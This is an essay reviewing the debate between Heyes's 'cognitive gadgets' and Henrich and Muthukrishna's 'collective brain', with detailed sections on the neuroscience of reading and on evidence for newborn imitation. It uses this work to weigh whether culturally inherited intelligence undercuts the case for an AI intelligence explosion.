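# Cognitive gadgets and the collective brain: how much of human intelligence is culturally inherited, and what follows for self-improving AI

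## Two accounts of inherited intelligence and the sceptical claim they bear on

Human beings live in almost every habitat on Earth, with the help of tools, recipes and institutions that no single person could have devised. Researchers in cultural evolution study how such knowledge builds up as people pass it on over generations. Two accounts from that field give culture an unusually large role in human intelligence. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, argues that people learn some of their basic mental mechanisms from others, including the ability to imitate and to work out what someone else is thinking. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard University, and Michael Muthukrishna, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics (LSE), argue that inventions come from large, connected populations more than from gifted individuals. Both accounts bear on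 a dispute about whether AI systems that improve AI would set off an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence.

### Three sources of a mental ability

A mental ability can draw on information from three sources. Genetic inheritance supplies what natural selection has built into the genes, such as a newborn's tendency to look at face-like patterns. Individual learning supplies what a person finds out directly from the world. Henrich's example is a hunter who works out the best time to hunt by watching when the prey comes out. Cultural inheritance supplies what a person gets from other people, such as the ability to read. No ability comes from one source alone, but one can still ask which source explains why an ability works well.

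Researchers look for the answer by comparing what a child can do with what the child has had a chance to learn. Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of Heyes's 2018 book, describes the best-known argument of this kind, the "poverty of the stimulus". If the evidence around a child is too thin to explain what the child comes to know, some of that knowledge must be innate. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this argument about grammar. Heyes reverses it, arguing that if a child's surroundings contain enough information to develop an ability, genes aren't needed to explain it. If the ability also varies with local customs and teaching, culture is the likely source.

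Not all culture accumulates. *The swashbuckling anthropologist* (Clarke and Heyes, 2016), a review essay on Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, calls cultural evolution cumulative when one person improves a product and someone in a later generation improves it again. The result is better than anything one person could achieve in a lifetime by trial and error or creative insight. Number systems are an example. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) recounts that many societies counted "1, 2, 3, many", and others counted on parts of the body up to 10, 12, 17 or 28. Written numerals, place value and a symbol for zero came later. The Hindu-Arabic system took shape largely in India, then spread through Persia and the Islamic world to Europe. Schoolchildren now use it to solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest people of earlier societies.

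### Heyes: mills as well as grist

Almost everyone in the field accepts that culture supplies much of the content of thought, such as beliefs, techniques and norms. Heyes calls this content the grist of the mind, and argues in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture also supplies many of the mills, the mechanisms that process the grist. She defines a cognitive gadget as a specialised mental mechanism that a person acquires through social interaction and that cultural selection has shaped, and a cognitive instinct as one shaped mainly by genetic evolution. Her model case of a gadget is reading, and she argues that imitation and mindreading (attributing thoughts, beliefs and feelings to others) are gadgets too. She extends the thesis to language, which she thinks children acquire through general-purpose learning and correction by adults, without an inborn grammar.

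Gerrans explains the dispute in terms of apps. Both sides agree that people end up with specialised apps. Heyes's opponents, the evolutionary psychologists, think that genes specify the apps and cultural learning merely starts them up. Heyes thinks cultural learning installs them.

Over the years of childhood, conversation, instruction and turn-taking games slowly shape a child's cognitive mechanisms until they resemble those of the people around the child. Across the population, cultural selection shapes these mechanisms as genetic selection shapes instincts. If one version of imitation lets people hunt or fight together more effectively, groups that have it will tend to attract more members or found more daughter groups, and that version spreads.

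None of this could begin from nothing, and Heyes grants children a genetic starter kit. As Clarke and Heyes describe it, the kit contains:

- a socially tolerant temperament, which gives children access to many possible teachers besides their mothers
- attention that favours other agents, above all their faces and voices
- unusually powerful general-purpose mechanisms of learning, memory and self-control.

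Clarke and Heyes call these resources partial, small and ordinary. In their view, the resources nudge development without programming it, and closely resemble what chimpanzees inherit, differing only in degree. The rival view, which they attribute to Henrich and the evolutionary psychologists, is that genes carry something like blueprints for whole, powerful and distinctively human mechanisms.

### Henrich and Muthukrishna: the collective brain

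Henrich and Muthukrishna start from populations. They call a population of people who learn from one another a collective brain, and treat it as the unit that produces innovations. Most inventions recombine things already in circulation, so the rate of invention depends on how many people there are, how well they are connected, how effectively they pass things on and how differently they think. A large population has more good ideas and more lucky accidents. It is also less likely to lose a rare skill by chance, the idea behind Henrich's model of lost technology in Tasmania. More connection usually speeds up invention, but only up to a point, because a population in which everyone copies the same early success may never develop a better alternative. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 and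 largely vanished from American roads after Ford's Model T arrived in 1908.

### Where the two accounts part

Heyes does not dispute most of this, but she and Henrich disagree about what makes people so good at learning from others.

Henrich's answer is culture-gene coevolution, the process in which culture changes which genes natural selection favours, and those genes in turn change the capacity for culture. For example, once people softened their food by cooking it, large jaw muscles lost their advantage, and a mutation that disrupted the muscles' growth could spread. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue similarly that as the stock of useful know-how grew, natural selection favoured brains that could acquire, store and pass on more of it. The human lineage added some 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and in their view those neurons were "for" learning from other people and teaching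 them, rather than for solving problems without help.

Heyes and Moore (2021), in *Henrich, Heyes, and Tomasello on the Cognitive Foundations of Cultural Evolution*, use Heyes's terms to describe Henrich's view that culture supplies the grist and genes supply the mills, the psychological mechanisms that let people take it in. The mills include a bias towards learning from skilled and prestigious people and a psychology for noticing and enforcing norms. Children need experience to develop them, but would do so in a broad range of environments. Henrich allows that culture sometimes changes the mills, but Heyes and Moore observe that his examples are reading and arithmetic, not the capacities for cultural learning that he regards as the secret of human success.

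Clarke and Heyes find this puzzling. If cultural evolution can produce complex tools, practices and belief systems that nobody designed, why should it not produce mental mechanisms too? They find hints of three replies in Henrich's book and accept none of them.

1. Talk of culturally acquired mechanisms might revive an outdated split between the innate and the acquired. But Henrich's own claim that tools and beliefs are cultural depends on that split just as much.
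2. Cultural adaptations might always end up in the genes. But a cultural solution can work so well that it removes the pressure for a genetic one. Cheese and yoghurt, which contain little lactose, slowed selection for the ability to digest milk.
3. The evidence might favour instincts. Henrich tends to take it as a sign of genetic origin if an ability appears before the age of five, if children outdo chimpanzees at it, or if it has an identifiable basis in the brain. But other people shape a child's development from infancy, chimpanzees lack both human powers of general learning and human surroundings, and every mental process has a basis in the brain.

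Clarke and Heyes also doubt that Henrich's leading examples need special mental mechanisms. People tend to learn from older and more successful individuals and from the majority, but so do many other animals. Clarke and Heyes suggest that these models attract more attention because they are bigger, more numerous or closer to food, and that ordinary learning explains the rest. Actively seeking information from others is not unique to humans either. Before its first solid meal, a young rat seeks out a feeding adult and eats whatever the adult is eating.

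These arguments show that Henrich's evidence is compatible with gadgets, but not that gadgets exist. Clarke and Heyes concede that an instinct for culture is not far-fetched, and that two million years would have been long enough for one to evolve. Heyes is a party to the dispute and co-wrote both descriptions of Henrich's view, so they are worth checking against his own writing.

Henrich, Blasi and colleagues (2022), in *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes*, largely confirm what she says. They treat human capacities for learning as adaptations that go back to natural selection, and they think mindreading is probably part of humans' evolved psychology. But they add that how far people develop it and the contexts in which they use it vary between societies, and they describe humans as "self-programmable to a degree not found in other species". Their position is closer to Heyes's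 than the labels "instinct" and "gadget" suggest.

Henrich and Muthukrishna say little about Heyes in *What Makes Us Smart?*, but what they say is friendly. They cite *Cognitive Gadgets* alongside Henrich's book to support the idea that human brains evolved genetically to hone their abilities during development, in response to the society around them. Heyes could agree with that, but they do not address the point in dispute, which is whether a child is born with a specific propensity to develop abilities such as mindreading, or only with a good general ability to learn and a tendency to attend to other people.

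If Heyes is right, a strong enough general learner, even a machine, can acquire specialised human abilities from what people say and do. Gerrans points out that large language models are general learners trained to predict text, yet they handle complex syntax. He leaves open how closely their inner structure resembles that of a human mind.

### What it could mean that intelligence is in civilization

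The sceptical claim is that most of what people call human intelligence is contained in civilization, because a human brain achieves little without language, tools and institutions. If so, a better artificial mind would not set off an intelligence explosion, as the AI researcher François Chollet has argued in an essay.

At least three different claims are at work here:

- The origin claim: culture accumulated most of the information behind human intelligence.
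- The location claim: problem-solving ability resides mainly in society and its tools, not in individual brains.
- The bottleneck claim: better individual minds would do little to speed up progress, because something else limits it.

The sceptic needs the bottleneck claim, which does not follow from the origin claim. Consider a restaurant cook who learned nearly everything she knows from other people, including the recipes, the knife work and the habit of tasting as she goes. The origin claim is true of her, but much of the skill is now in her head. In a strange kitchen with a basket of food and no books, she will still make a good dinner, while a beginner will not. The owner also can't tell from the history of her skill whether a better cook would speed up service. To find out, the owner has to look at what is holding up the kitchen. A better cook will shorten the wait a good deal if the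 present cook is slow, but hardly at all if the delay comes from having only one small oven.

Heyes's and Henrich's accounts both support the origin claim. Heyes's supports it somewhat more, because it holds that culture supplied cognitive mechanisms as well as their contents. In Henrich's account, genes carry a larger share of the information, though they acquired it under selection pressures that culture created.

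Gadgets give the location claim little support, because a gadget is a mechanism in one person's brain. The idea of a collective brain comes closer to the claim. In an essay for the online magazine Evonomics, Russell and Muthukrishna write that innovations no more require a specific innovator than thoughts require a particular neuron. Multiple invention is common, which supports their view. For example, several people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection. But this shows only that any one inventor is replaceable. A brain that can spare any given neuron would still work much worse if all its neurons were slower.

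Patent records are better evidence that surroundings matter. Henrich and Muthukrishna report work by Winkler and colleagues that used the variety of surnames in American counties between 1880 and 1940 as a stand-in for the variety of ways of thinking. People with the same surname produced more patents in more diverse counties. Because inventive people may have moved to such places, Winkler and colleagues also looked at immigration caused by unrelated factors, such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways. They found that larger inflows raised patenting among native-born residents too.

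So the same person can be more inventive in a better network, but this does not mean that the ability stays in the network. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that collective brains make each brain in them more innovative, and in their later paper they describe literacy and numeracy as upgrades that give people new mental capacities. People carry such upgrades with them, as the cook does.

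Neither account offers much that bears directly on the bottleneck claim. Muthukrishna comes nearest in the LSE press release *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), where he says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". He grants that people vary in raw skill but thinks that exposure to new and different ideas is what predicts a Steve Jobs. He is comparing two advantages within the ordinary human range, which leaves open what a mind well outside that range would do with the same exposure. Heyes's starter kit gives some reason to expect that the quality of individual minds matters, because it includes stronger general learning and self-control. On her account, this modest improvement in individual brains helped to make all the gadgets possible.

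## Reading: a brain mechanism that culture is known to have built

Heyes models her cognitive gadgets on reading because nobody on either side of the debate thinks that people evolved to read. Writing is only about 5,000 to 6,000 years old. Natural selection can spread a simple trait in a few thousand years, as it did with adults' ability to digest milk. But a specialised mechanism for reading would probably need many genetic changes, and for most of the history of writing very few people could have benefited from them. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026), a review of the neuroscience, notes that literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years. Children also have to learn the links between letters and sounds from other people, because these links are conventions that can't be worked out by studying the physical world.

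### What a reader acquires

Children who start to read usually speak the language already, so they know what many words sound like and what they mean. They lack a way to get from marks on a page to those sounds and meanings. The dual-route model, one of two leading accounts of how readers manage this, starts with the recognition of letters. From there it describes two routes, which can work in parallel:

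- The sublexical route works with parts of words. It turns each letter or cluster of letters, such as "sh", into the sound it usually stands for, then strings the sounds together. This is how people can pronounce an invented word such as "lerm".
- The lexical route goes straight from the whole printed word to a stored pronunciation and meaning. English readers need it for words that break the rules, such as "yacht".

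Brain damage can impair one route and largely spare the other. People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but have trouble with invented ones. People with surface dyslexia can sound out invented words but misread irregular words such as "yacht" by pronouncing them as they are spelled.

The rival account, the triangle model, describes a network that links spelling, sound and meaning, rather than a separate rulebook and word list. Its connections grow stronger or weaker with experience. Reading invented words depends more on the links from spelling to sound, and reading irregular words depends more on the links through meaning. In both models a reader has to build new connections from print, so it hardly matters for the question of inheritance which one is right.

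### The visual word form area

In 1892 the French neurologist Joseph Jules Déjerine described a patient, Monsieur C., who could no longer read. Fernandes and Kolinsky (2015), in *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, recount that he could still write and had no other cognitive disorder. The damage was on the underside of the brain, towards the back, in a region that handles visual recognition. Researchers now call part of this region in the left hemisphere the visual word form area.

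The area responds more strongly to words than to other images, and it is in much the same place in readers of different languages and scripts. Ghuman and colleagues report that electrically stimulating it in patients being treated for epilepsy disrupts reading but not the naming of objects or faces.

Reading is a recent invention, yet surprisingly it ends up in the same place in almost everyone's brain. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's explanation, the neuronal recycling hypothesis, is that reading takes over brain tissue that evolved for a similar job, such as recognising objects and faces. If this is right, the area should respond more to words as people learn to read, and it may respond less to other images because they now compete with words for the same space.

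In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues looked for both effects in 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten were illiterate, 22 had never gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had gone to school and learned as children. Including the late readers let the team separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Participants looked at letter strings, faces, houses, tools and checkerboards in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The team compared each person's brain responses with their reading speed.

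The visual word form area responded much more strongly to letter strings in better readers. Differences in reading performance accounted for 46.5% of the variation in this response between people. People who learned to read late showed most of the increase, although they read only moderately well, and greater fluency added little.

The changes went beyond vision. In literate people, written sentences activated almost the whole left-hemisphere network for spoken language. A region that processes speech sounds also responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. This fits earlier findings that literacy teaches people to pick out and manipulate the smallest sounds in speech.

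### Does reading displace other kinds of seeing?

Dehaene and colleagues found less evidence of competition. In the visual word form area, faces produced a weaker response in 11 literate adults than in the ten illiterate adults with a similar social and economic background, but the trend across all 63 people was not statistically significant. The response to faces was weaker in the tissue around the spots most sensitive to faces but not at the spots themselves, as if reading had kept the response from spreading. This difference appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children.

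Comparing different people at one moment can't rule out other differences between them. In *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) followed the same people in northern India over time. For six months, a professional teacher taught Hindi-speaking adults to read Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Of the 51 adults who began the study, 30 remained in the final analysis, 21 of them taught and nine untaught.

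The taught group's average letter score rose from 10 to 34, and its average word score rose from 0.6 to 7. The untaught group did not improve. In the taught group, activity in the visual cortex also became more closely coordinated with activity in deeper structures that help control eye movements and attention. So even a few months of lessons can change an adult brain, though the sample was small. The untaught group received no other training, so practice with any intricate symbols might have had the same effect on the brain.

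Skeide and colleagues scanned people at rest, which reveals little about whether words and faces compete. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (2019), Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues tested this directly by showing text, faces and other images to more than 90 adults in northern India, ranging from people who could not read at all to skilled readers. Literacy was associated with stronger responses to other images in early visual areas, and it did not reduce the extent of the response to anything besides text. Responses to text and to faces were also more alike in readers than in non-readers. In *Learning to read boosts the visual brain* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2019), Falk Huettig, who co-led the study, describes the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours.

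Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues later ran the only randomised trial to compare the brain's responses to words and other images, reported in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024). They randomly assigned 48 five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, either in letters and their sounds or in spoken language. Before and after the lessons, they measured the children's responses to words, faces and cars with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

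After the lessons, the children who had learned letters responded more strongly to words, relative to cars, than the other group did. Most of this difference came from a fall in the other group's response to words, which no theory had predicted, so the result supports recycling less than the overall difference suggests. Among the children who had learned letters, those whose response to words rose most also tended to respond more to faces. Competition between words and faces would produce the opposite pattern, though a change in alertness could have raised both responses. Two weeks were also too short for either group to develop a stronger response to words than to other images.

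The findings do conflict, and differences in the ages and time spans studied may explain only part of the conflict. Yeatman and colleagues cite another study that followed children through primary school and found that some tissue that had responded to images of limbs came to respond to words, so some competition may take years to show. Although there is good evidence that reading reuses older visual tissue, the evidence that this harms older abilities is weak. Yeatman and colleagues know of no behavioural evidence that literacy damages any other kind of visual perception, and they cite work that associates it with better recognition of faces and objects.

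### Dyslexia and the marks of an instinct

Reading has features that people often take as marks of an instinct. It depends on a particular place in the brain, and damage there can remove it while sparing other abilities. Heyes and Chris Frith concluded from the case of print in 2014 that dedicated brain structure alone is not evidence of genetic inheritance. Strickland and Jacob explain this conclusion clearly in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, although they reject Heyes's comparison of mindreading with reading print. The conclusion removes one of Henrich's signs of genetic origin.

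A heritable disorder of an ability does not prove that the ability is an instinct either, as developmental dyslexia shows. People with dyslexia have severe difficulty learning to read and spell, without the brain injury that caused Monsieur C.'s problem. The disorder runs in families, partly for genetic reasons, even though reading is a cultural invention.

The inference fails because genes can affect a skill without having evolved to produce it. A heritable tremor would make it hard to play the violin, but that would not show that people evolved genes for playing it. Reading draws on many older abilities, including vision, attention and the processing of speech sounds. *Dyslexia as a Neurodevelopmental Disorder* describes a network of brain systems that readers have to specialise and coordinate, and a failure in any of them could make reading difficult.

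Brain scans of people with dyslexia need similarly careful interpretation. Dyslexic children show reduced activity in the speech region that responds more strongly in literate adults than in illiterate ones. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that this reduced activity may result from the abnormal way these children learn to read, rather than cause their dyslexia. Skeide and colleagues raise the same possibility about differences in the thalamus, one of the deep structures that changed in their newly taught readers.

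Reading therefore strongly supports the origin claim, at least for this ability, but it does not support the location claim. Monsieur C. still lived in a literate country full of books, but he could no longer read them after he lost a small part of his brain.

### Inherited wiring and deliberate design

Genes influence reading too. Ghuman and colleagues argue that the visual word form area develops where it does because that patch of the brain is already wired to regions that handle speech and meaning. Studies of infants and of children who can't yet read have found such connections. In Ghuman and colleagues' model, the connections evolved for older tasks that resemble the two routes of reading. A listener who watches a speaker's lips matches visible shapes to sounds in a regular way, much as a reader sounds out letters. Someone who names an object has to retrieve an arbitrary word for it,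 much as a reader has to recall how "yacht" is pronounced.

Reading disorders offer some support for this. People with phonological dyslexia often have trouble lip-reading, and those with surface dyslexia often have trouble naming things. But Ghuman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that lip-reading and word reading share a pathway in the same people.

Martin, Durisko and colleagues (2019), in *The VWFA Is the Home of Orthographic Learning*, tested whether the shapes of letters determine where in the brain people learn to read them. They taught people an artificial script in which pictures of houses stood for the sounds of English. Houses normally activate a different part of the brain, yet people learned the new script in the visual word form area. The location seems to depend less on what the symbols look like than on the task of connecting them to language.

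This leaves room for a moderate version of the rival view. In *Cognitive instincts versus cognitive gadgets*, Roige and Carruthers (2019) object that Heyes argues against an outdated version of nativism. They say most nativists now believe only in partly specified learning systems, which children build up through learning in a particular domain. Reading shows that a specialised mechanism can develop without even that much preparation for its own task, but it does not show that imitation or mindreading develops in the same way. In *Testing cognitive gadgets*, a reply to her critics, Heyes (2019) says she would change her account of the starter kit if evidence showed that people inherit specific predispositions to develop specialised mechanisms. Early wiring between vision and language might count as such a predisposition for language, but its usefulness for reading is a lucky by-product.

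In Heyes's theory, cultural selection shaped the gadgets without anyone planning them. Reading is also unusual because it depends on writing systems, and Morin (2019), in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?*, points out that a few people typically put such a system together by pairing existing symbols with sounds. Writing also spread easily from one society to another. The alphabet that began in Egypt long outlived the Egyptian empire, so its success did not depend on that of the group that invented it.

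Heyes replies that a writing system is grist, while the mechanism for reading it is a mill. She accepts that deliberately designed literacy programmes now help to build the mill too, but she knows of nobody who has tried to design a programme to give people the ability to imitate or to read minds. The distinction is fair, but it makes reading less useful as her model case, because reading proves that people can inherit a mental mechanism through culture, but not that unplanned cultural selection can produce one.

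### The argument from laborious instruction

A more obvious difference, according to critics, is that reading is hard to learn. Morin writes that literacy never appears without training and often fails to develop even with a great deal of it. Most societies in history had no writing until they met a society that had it. By contrast, Roige and Carruthers say that children learn to talk, imitate and read minds early, easily and without explicit instruction.

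Heyes disputes part of the factual claim. She argues that imitation and mindreading develop later than nativists say, and that adults do a lot to teach children to talk and to understand other minds. But she admits she still feels that learning to read is laborious, while learning these other skills is "like falling off a log". She offers two explanations for why that feeling might be wrong.

The first is enjoyment. Children learn to talk and imitate during play and conversation, when they enjoy taking turns and being understood. They usually learn to read at school, away from their families, or in place of something more fun, such as listening to a story. Adults may assume that a child who is having a good time isn't working hard.

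The second is measurement. Schools test reading closely, so everyone knows that some people read badly. Heyes knows of no standard test of imitation for typical adults, and the familiar tests of mindreading cover only small parts of the skill, so people can assume that almost everyone becomes an expert. In one fuller test of mindreading, viewers watch a film of four people spending an evening together, pausing every few minutes to say what a character is thinking or feeling. Typical adults scored from 40% to 93%. Heyes also cites work that found marked differences in the grammar that ordinary adults use in their native language. She predicts that better tests will reveal more variation, and that the feeling that these skills come easily will then fade.

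Her reply is convincing about effort, because how hard something seems is a poor guide to how much learning it takes. Age matters too. The adults in Skeide and colleagues' study reached roughly a first-grader's level in six months, according to Nautilus' *Learning to Read in Your 30s Profoundly Transforms the Brain*. In the same article, Huettig says that learning to read appears to be much easier for adults than learning a new language, which few people would say of small children.

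But variation among adults doesn't settle where a skill comes from, because inherited traits such as height vary too. Heyes's two explanations also don't refute Morin's strongest point, that every known society has had speech but not all have had reading. That could be because children are born prepared for speech, or because every child grows up around people who talk and, until recently, very few grew up around print. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need cases where children have had unusually little chance to learn from others, or where training changes what children can do.

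## Imitation: newborns, training studies and the problem of where copying comes from

Newborns have had almost no chance to learn from other people, so if they can imitate, the ability is probably inborn. That is why psychologists have argued for more than 40 years about whether they can. In this debate, imitating someone means moving the parts of your body in the same way as they do. A boy imitates the men beside him if he clasps his hands behind his back because they have, but not if he only walks in the same direction.

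### The correspondence problem

The boy can see the men's hands meet behind their backs. When he makes the same movement, he can't see his own hands, but he feels his shoulders turn and his fingers touch. These feelings are nothing like what he saw, yet he somehow makes a movement that looks right to an onlooker. Psychologists call the question of how he does this the correspondence problem. It is less of a puzzle for vocal sounds, which people can hear themselves make, and for hand movements they can watch themselves make. It is hardest for facial movements, because people can't see their own faces without a mirror.

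In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants in their first weeks of life could copy an adult who stuck out their tongue or opened their mouth. Their first experiment had only six infants. Because babies often stick out their tongues anyway, Meltzoff and Moore checked whether infants did so more often while watching an adult do it than while watching a different gesture. The result was surprising because most psychologists had accepted Jean Piaget's view that infants learn to imitate in the second half of their first year.

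Meltzoff and Moore concluded that people are born with a solution to the correspondence problem. They proposed a mechanism that represents seen and felt movements in the same format, as relations between organs such as the lips and tongue, and detects when the two match. Other researchers have identified this mechanism with mirror neurons. These brain cells, first found in macaques, fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees the action.

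Heyes objects that neither version explains how the device works. The first doesn't specify how the brain gets from the sight of a tongue to a relation between organs, or from that relation to a movement. The second relies on mirror neurons but doesn't specify how they connect the sight to the movement.

### Do newborns imitate?

Attempts to repeat the 1977 result, mostly with small samples, had mixed success. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, reported the largest study to follow the same infants over time. They had expected to find imitation and planned to test whether it predicted later social abilities.

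The team tested 106 infants at about one, three, six and nine weeks of age. At each session an experimenter presented 11 displays for a minute each, alternating 15 seconds of demonstration with 15 seconds of keeping still:

- four facial gestures: tongue protrusion, mouth opening, a happy face and a sad face
- two hand gestures: extending the index finger and grasping
- three sounds: "mmm", "eee" and a click of the tongue
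- two moving objects: a spoon pushed through a tube and a box that opened.

Scorers then watched the videos and counted how often the infants made each of the nine human gestures. This let the team compare an infant's response to a matching gesture with its response to ten other displays. Earlier experimenters usually had only one or a few comparisons.

The 64 infants with enough data to follow over time did not make any gesture more often after seeing it than after seeing all ten alternatives. Tongue protrusion came closest. Infants stuck out their tongues more often in response to a protruding tongue than to seven of the other displays, but not significantly more often than to an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

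Oostenbroek and colleagues also showed how the choice of comparison could produce a positive result. If they had compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening, as many earlier researchers did, they would have found imitation at one and nine weeks, but if they had compared it only with the happy face, they would have found none at any age. Heyes's explanation is that babies stick out their tongues when excited, including by flashing lights and lively music, and that seeing someone else do it excites them.

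Thirteen researchers, many of whom had reported positive results themselves, disagreed. In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) listed 11 flaws in the design. For example, the study tested whether infants imitated an "eee" sound, which young infants can't produce. The infants sat through 11 displays in quick succession, some while drowsy, and only 25 of the 106 completed every display at every age. They also saw each gesture for at most 30 seconds. An earlier review of 23 studies had found evidence of imitation in every study that showed the gesture for a minute or more, but in only 31% of those that showed it for 40 seconds or less.

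Meltzoff and colleagues also reanalysed the data, comparing infants' response to a protruding tongue with their average response to the ten other displays. At all four ages, infants stuck out their tongues significantly more when shown a protruding tongue, although the effects were small to moderate. Meltzoff's team argued that requiring a significant difference from every other display was too strict. Even if infants do imitate, a study with an 80% chance of detecting each difference would be expected to detect only about eight of the ten.

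That is a fair criticism, but the average includes responses to a spoon and a box, which may excite babies less than a lively face does. A protruding tongue could therefore draw a greater response than the average without any imitation.

Oostenbroek, Redshaw and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating the neonatal imitation hypothesis*, answered that the criticisms of their design were made after the fact, and proposed using only some of the original comparisons. Meltzoff and colleagues pointed out in a rejoinder, *Eliciting imitation in early infancy* (2018), that they had taken their criticisms from earlier publications. They then reran the analysis using only faces. Infants still stuck out their tongues more in response to the tongue than they did, on average, in response to the opening mouth, the happy face and the sad face.

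Excitement at faces in general can't explain this result, but infants might still find the face with the protruding tongue the most exciting of the four. To rule that out, researchers need to show that infants match several gestures, making each one more often after seeing it than after seeing the others. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues reported this pattern in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* (2019). Their infants, who were no more than three days old, matched tongue protrusion, an upward tilt of the head and movements of particular fingers.

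But the experimenters in that study had no fixed rule for when to stop demonstrating a gesture, as Davis, Redshaw and colleagues point out in their 2021 meta-analysis, *Does neonatal imitation exist?* The average demonstration lasted 192 seconds for one gesture and 359 for another. An experimenter who unconsciously stopped just after the infant made a matching movement would make imitation look more common than it was.

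Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from 26 papers and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The results varied greatly, and none of 13 differences in method that earlier reviewers had thought important, such as how long infants saw each gesture, explained the variation. The only factor that did was the researchers' institution. Six of the 16 research groups consistently found imitation. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with negative results were never published.

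Davis and colleagues offer two interpretations. Newborns may imitate only under conditions that some laboratories create but do not describe, or they may not imitate at all, and the positive results may come from bias or unusual practices in particular laboratories. All seven authors had worked on the 2016 study, so they are not neutral, but the remedy they propose is fair to both sides. Laboratories with no stake in the answer would run the same experiment, following a plan published in advance.

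There is some evidence that newborns match tongue protrusion, and much weaker evidence that they match anything else. Any such matching may matter little for later development. In *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), Oostenbroek's group reported that infants who seemed to imitate more as newborns did not later show more advanced social behaviour.

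These findings remove the best evidence for an imitation instinct, but they don't prove that people learn to imitate. Inherited traits can develop after birth, as teeth do. Heyes accepts that an inherited mechanism for imitation could appear later in life, but she argues that there is no good evidence for one and that learning can explain how imitation develops.

### How experience could link seeing and doing

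Her theory, associative sequence learning, relies on a kind of learning found throughout the animal kingdom. When two events repeatedly occur together, the brain strengthens the connection between its representations of them. A dog that always hears a bell before dinner comes to expect food when the bell rings. In the same way, a person who repeatedly sees an action while performing it links the sight of the action to the command to perform it, so that later the sight alone activates the command.

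This is simple for hands, because a baby can see her own fist open and close. For her face and much of her body, she needs help from mirrors or from adults who copy her. Synchronous activities such as dancing and drill also help, because each person makes a movement while watching others make the same one.

Suppose a baby raises her eyebrows and her father raises his in response. She sees raised eyebrows while raising her own. One such exchange has little effect, but parents imitate their babies' faces repeatedly, and eventually the sight of raised eyebrows activates the command to raise her own. She never has to work out that her forehead resembles her father's. If he had always frowned in reply, she would have learned to raise her eyebrows at a frown.

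One link lets her copy one familiar movement, but she needs several to copy a new sequence. Suppose she is now a child, and an uncle raises his eyebrows, puffs out his cheeks and sticks out his tongue. Her brain can learn the order of his movements, as it can with any series of events. If she already has a link for each movement, seeing them activates the three commands in the same order, and she can learn the sequence almost as if she were practising it. If she has no link for puffed cheeks, she will have trouble with that part. The links let her imitate her uncle but don't compel her to.

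On this account, humans imitate better than other animals mainly because they grow up among mirrors, games, rituals and people who copy them. A greater capacity for associative learning may help, but Heyes thinks it matters less.

### What training can change

If experience builds the links, new experience should be able to change them. Adults often copy other people's movements without meaning to, but they usually don't copy a robot's. Press, Bird and colleagues briefly trained adults by having them make hand movements while watching a robotic hand make the same ones. Afterwards, the adults imitated the robot as much as they imitated people. This rules out an imitation mechanism that can respond only to human bodies.

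Watching someone's index finger move normally prepares the muscles of one's own index finger, an effect that researchers attribute to mirror neurons. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move, and their index finger whenever they saw a little finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move prepared the muscles of the little finger instead. This training should not have been able to reverse the mirror response if the response came from a fixed, inborn match, or if experience could only strengthen such a match.

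To test what people learn when they copy a sequence, Bird, Leighton and Heyes had them watch someone press a complicated series of keys. The observers could reproduce the series if they placed their fingers on the same keys as the person they had watched, but not if they crossed their hands, so that the right hand worked the left-hand keys, or had to use their thumbs. They therefore hadn't simply memorised which keys to press, since that would have helped just as much with crossed hands, or formed an abstract plan that any part of the body could carry out. Associative sequence learning predicts this limit, because each link connects a sight to the movement of a particular body part. But an inborn mechanism could also work separately for each body part, so this is weaker evidence against an instinct than the reversal is.

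Critics of the training studies also object more generally that the way an ability can be changed in adults may not be the way it first develops. Someone can learn to write with the other hand, but this does not show that the original preference was learned. Heyes replies that her theory predicts the results, while the instinct theory has difficulty explaining them, though she doesn't claim that this is strict proof.

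She also cites a finding that infants who were better at associative learning at one month tended to be better imitators at nine months. In another study, training seven- to nine-month-olds by pairing sights with movements changed brain responses that researchers take as signs of imitation. The second finding is better evidence, because the first could reflect a general difference in how quickly infants develop.

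The training method could also test Henrich's view that genes and culture evolved together. If natural selection had prepared people to acquire the links, they should learn to match a movement faster than they learn an unnatural pairing. Heyes says she has looked for such an advantage and found no evidence of it.

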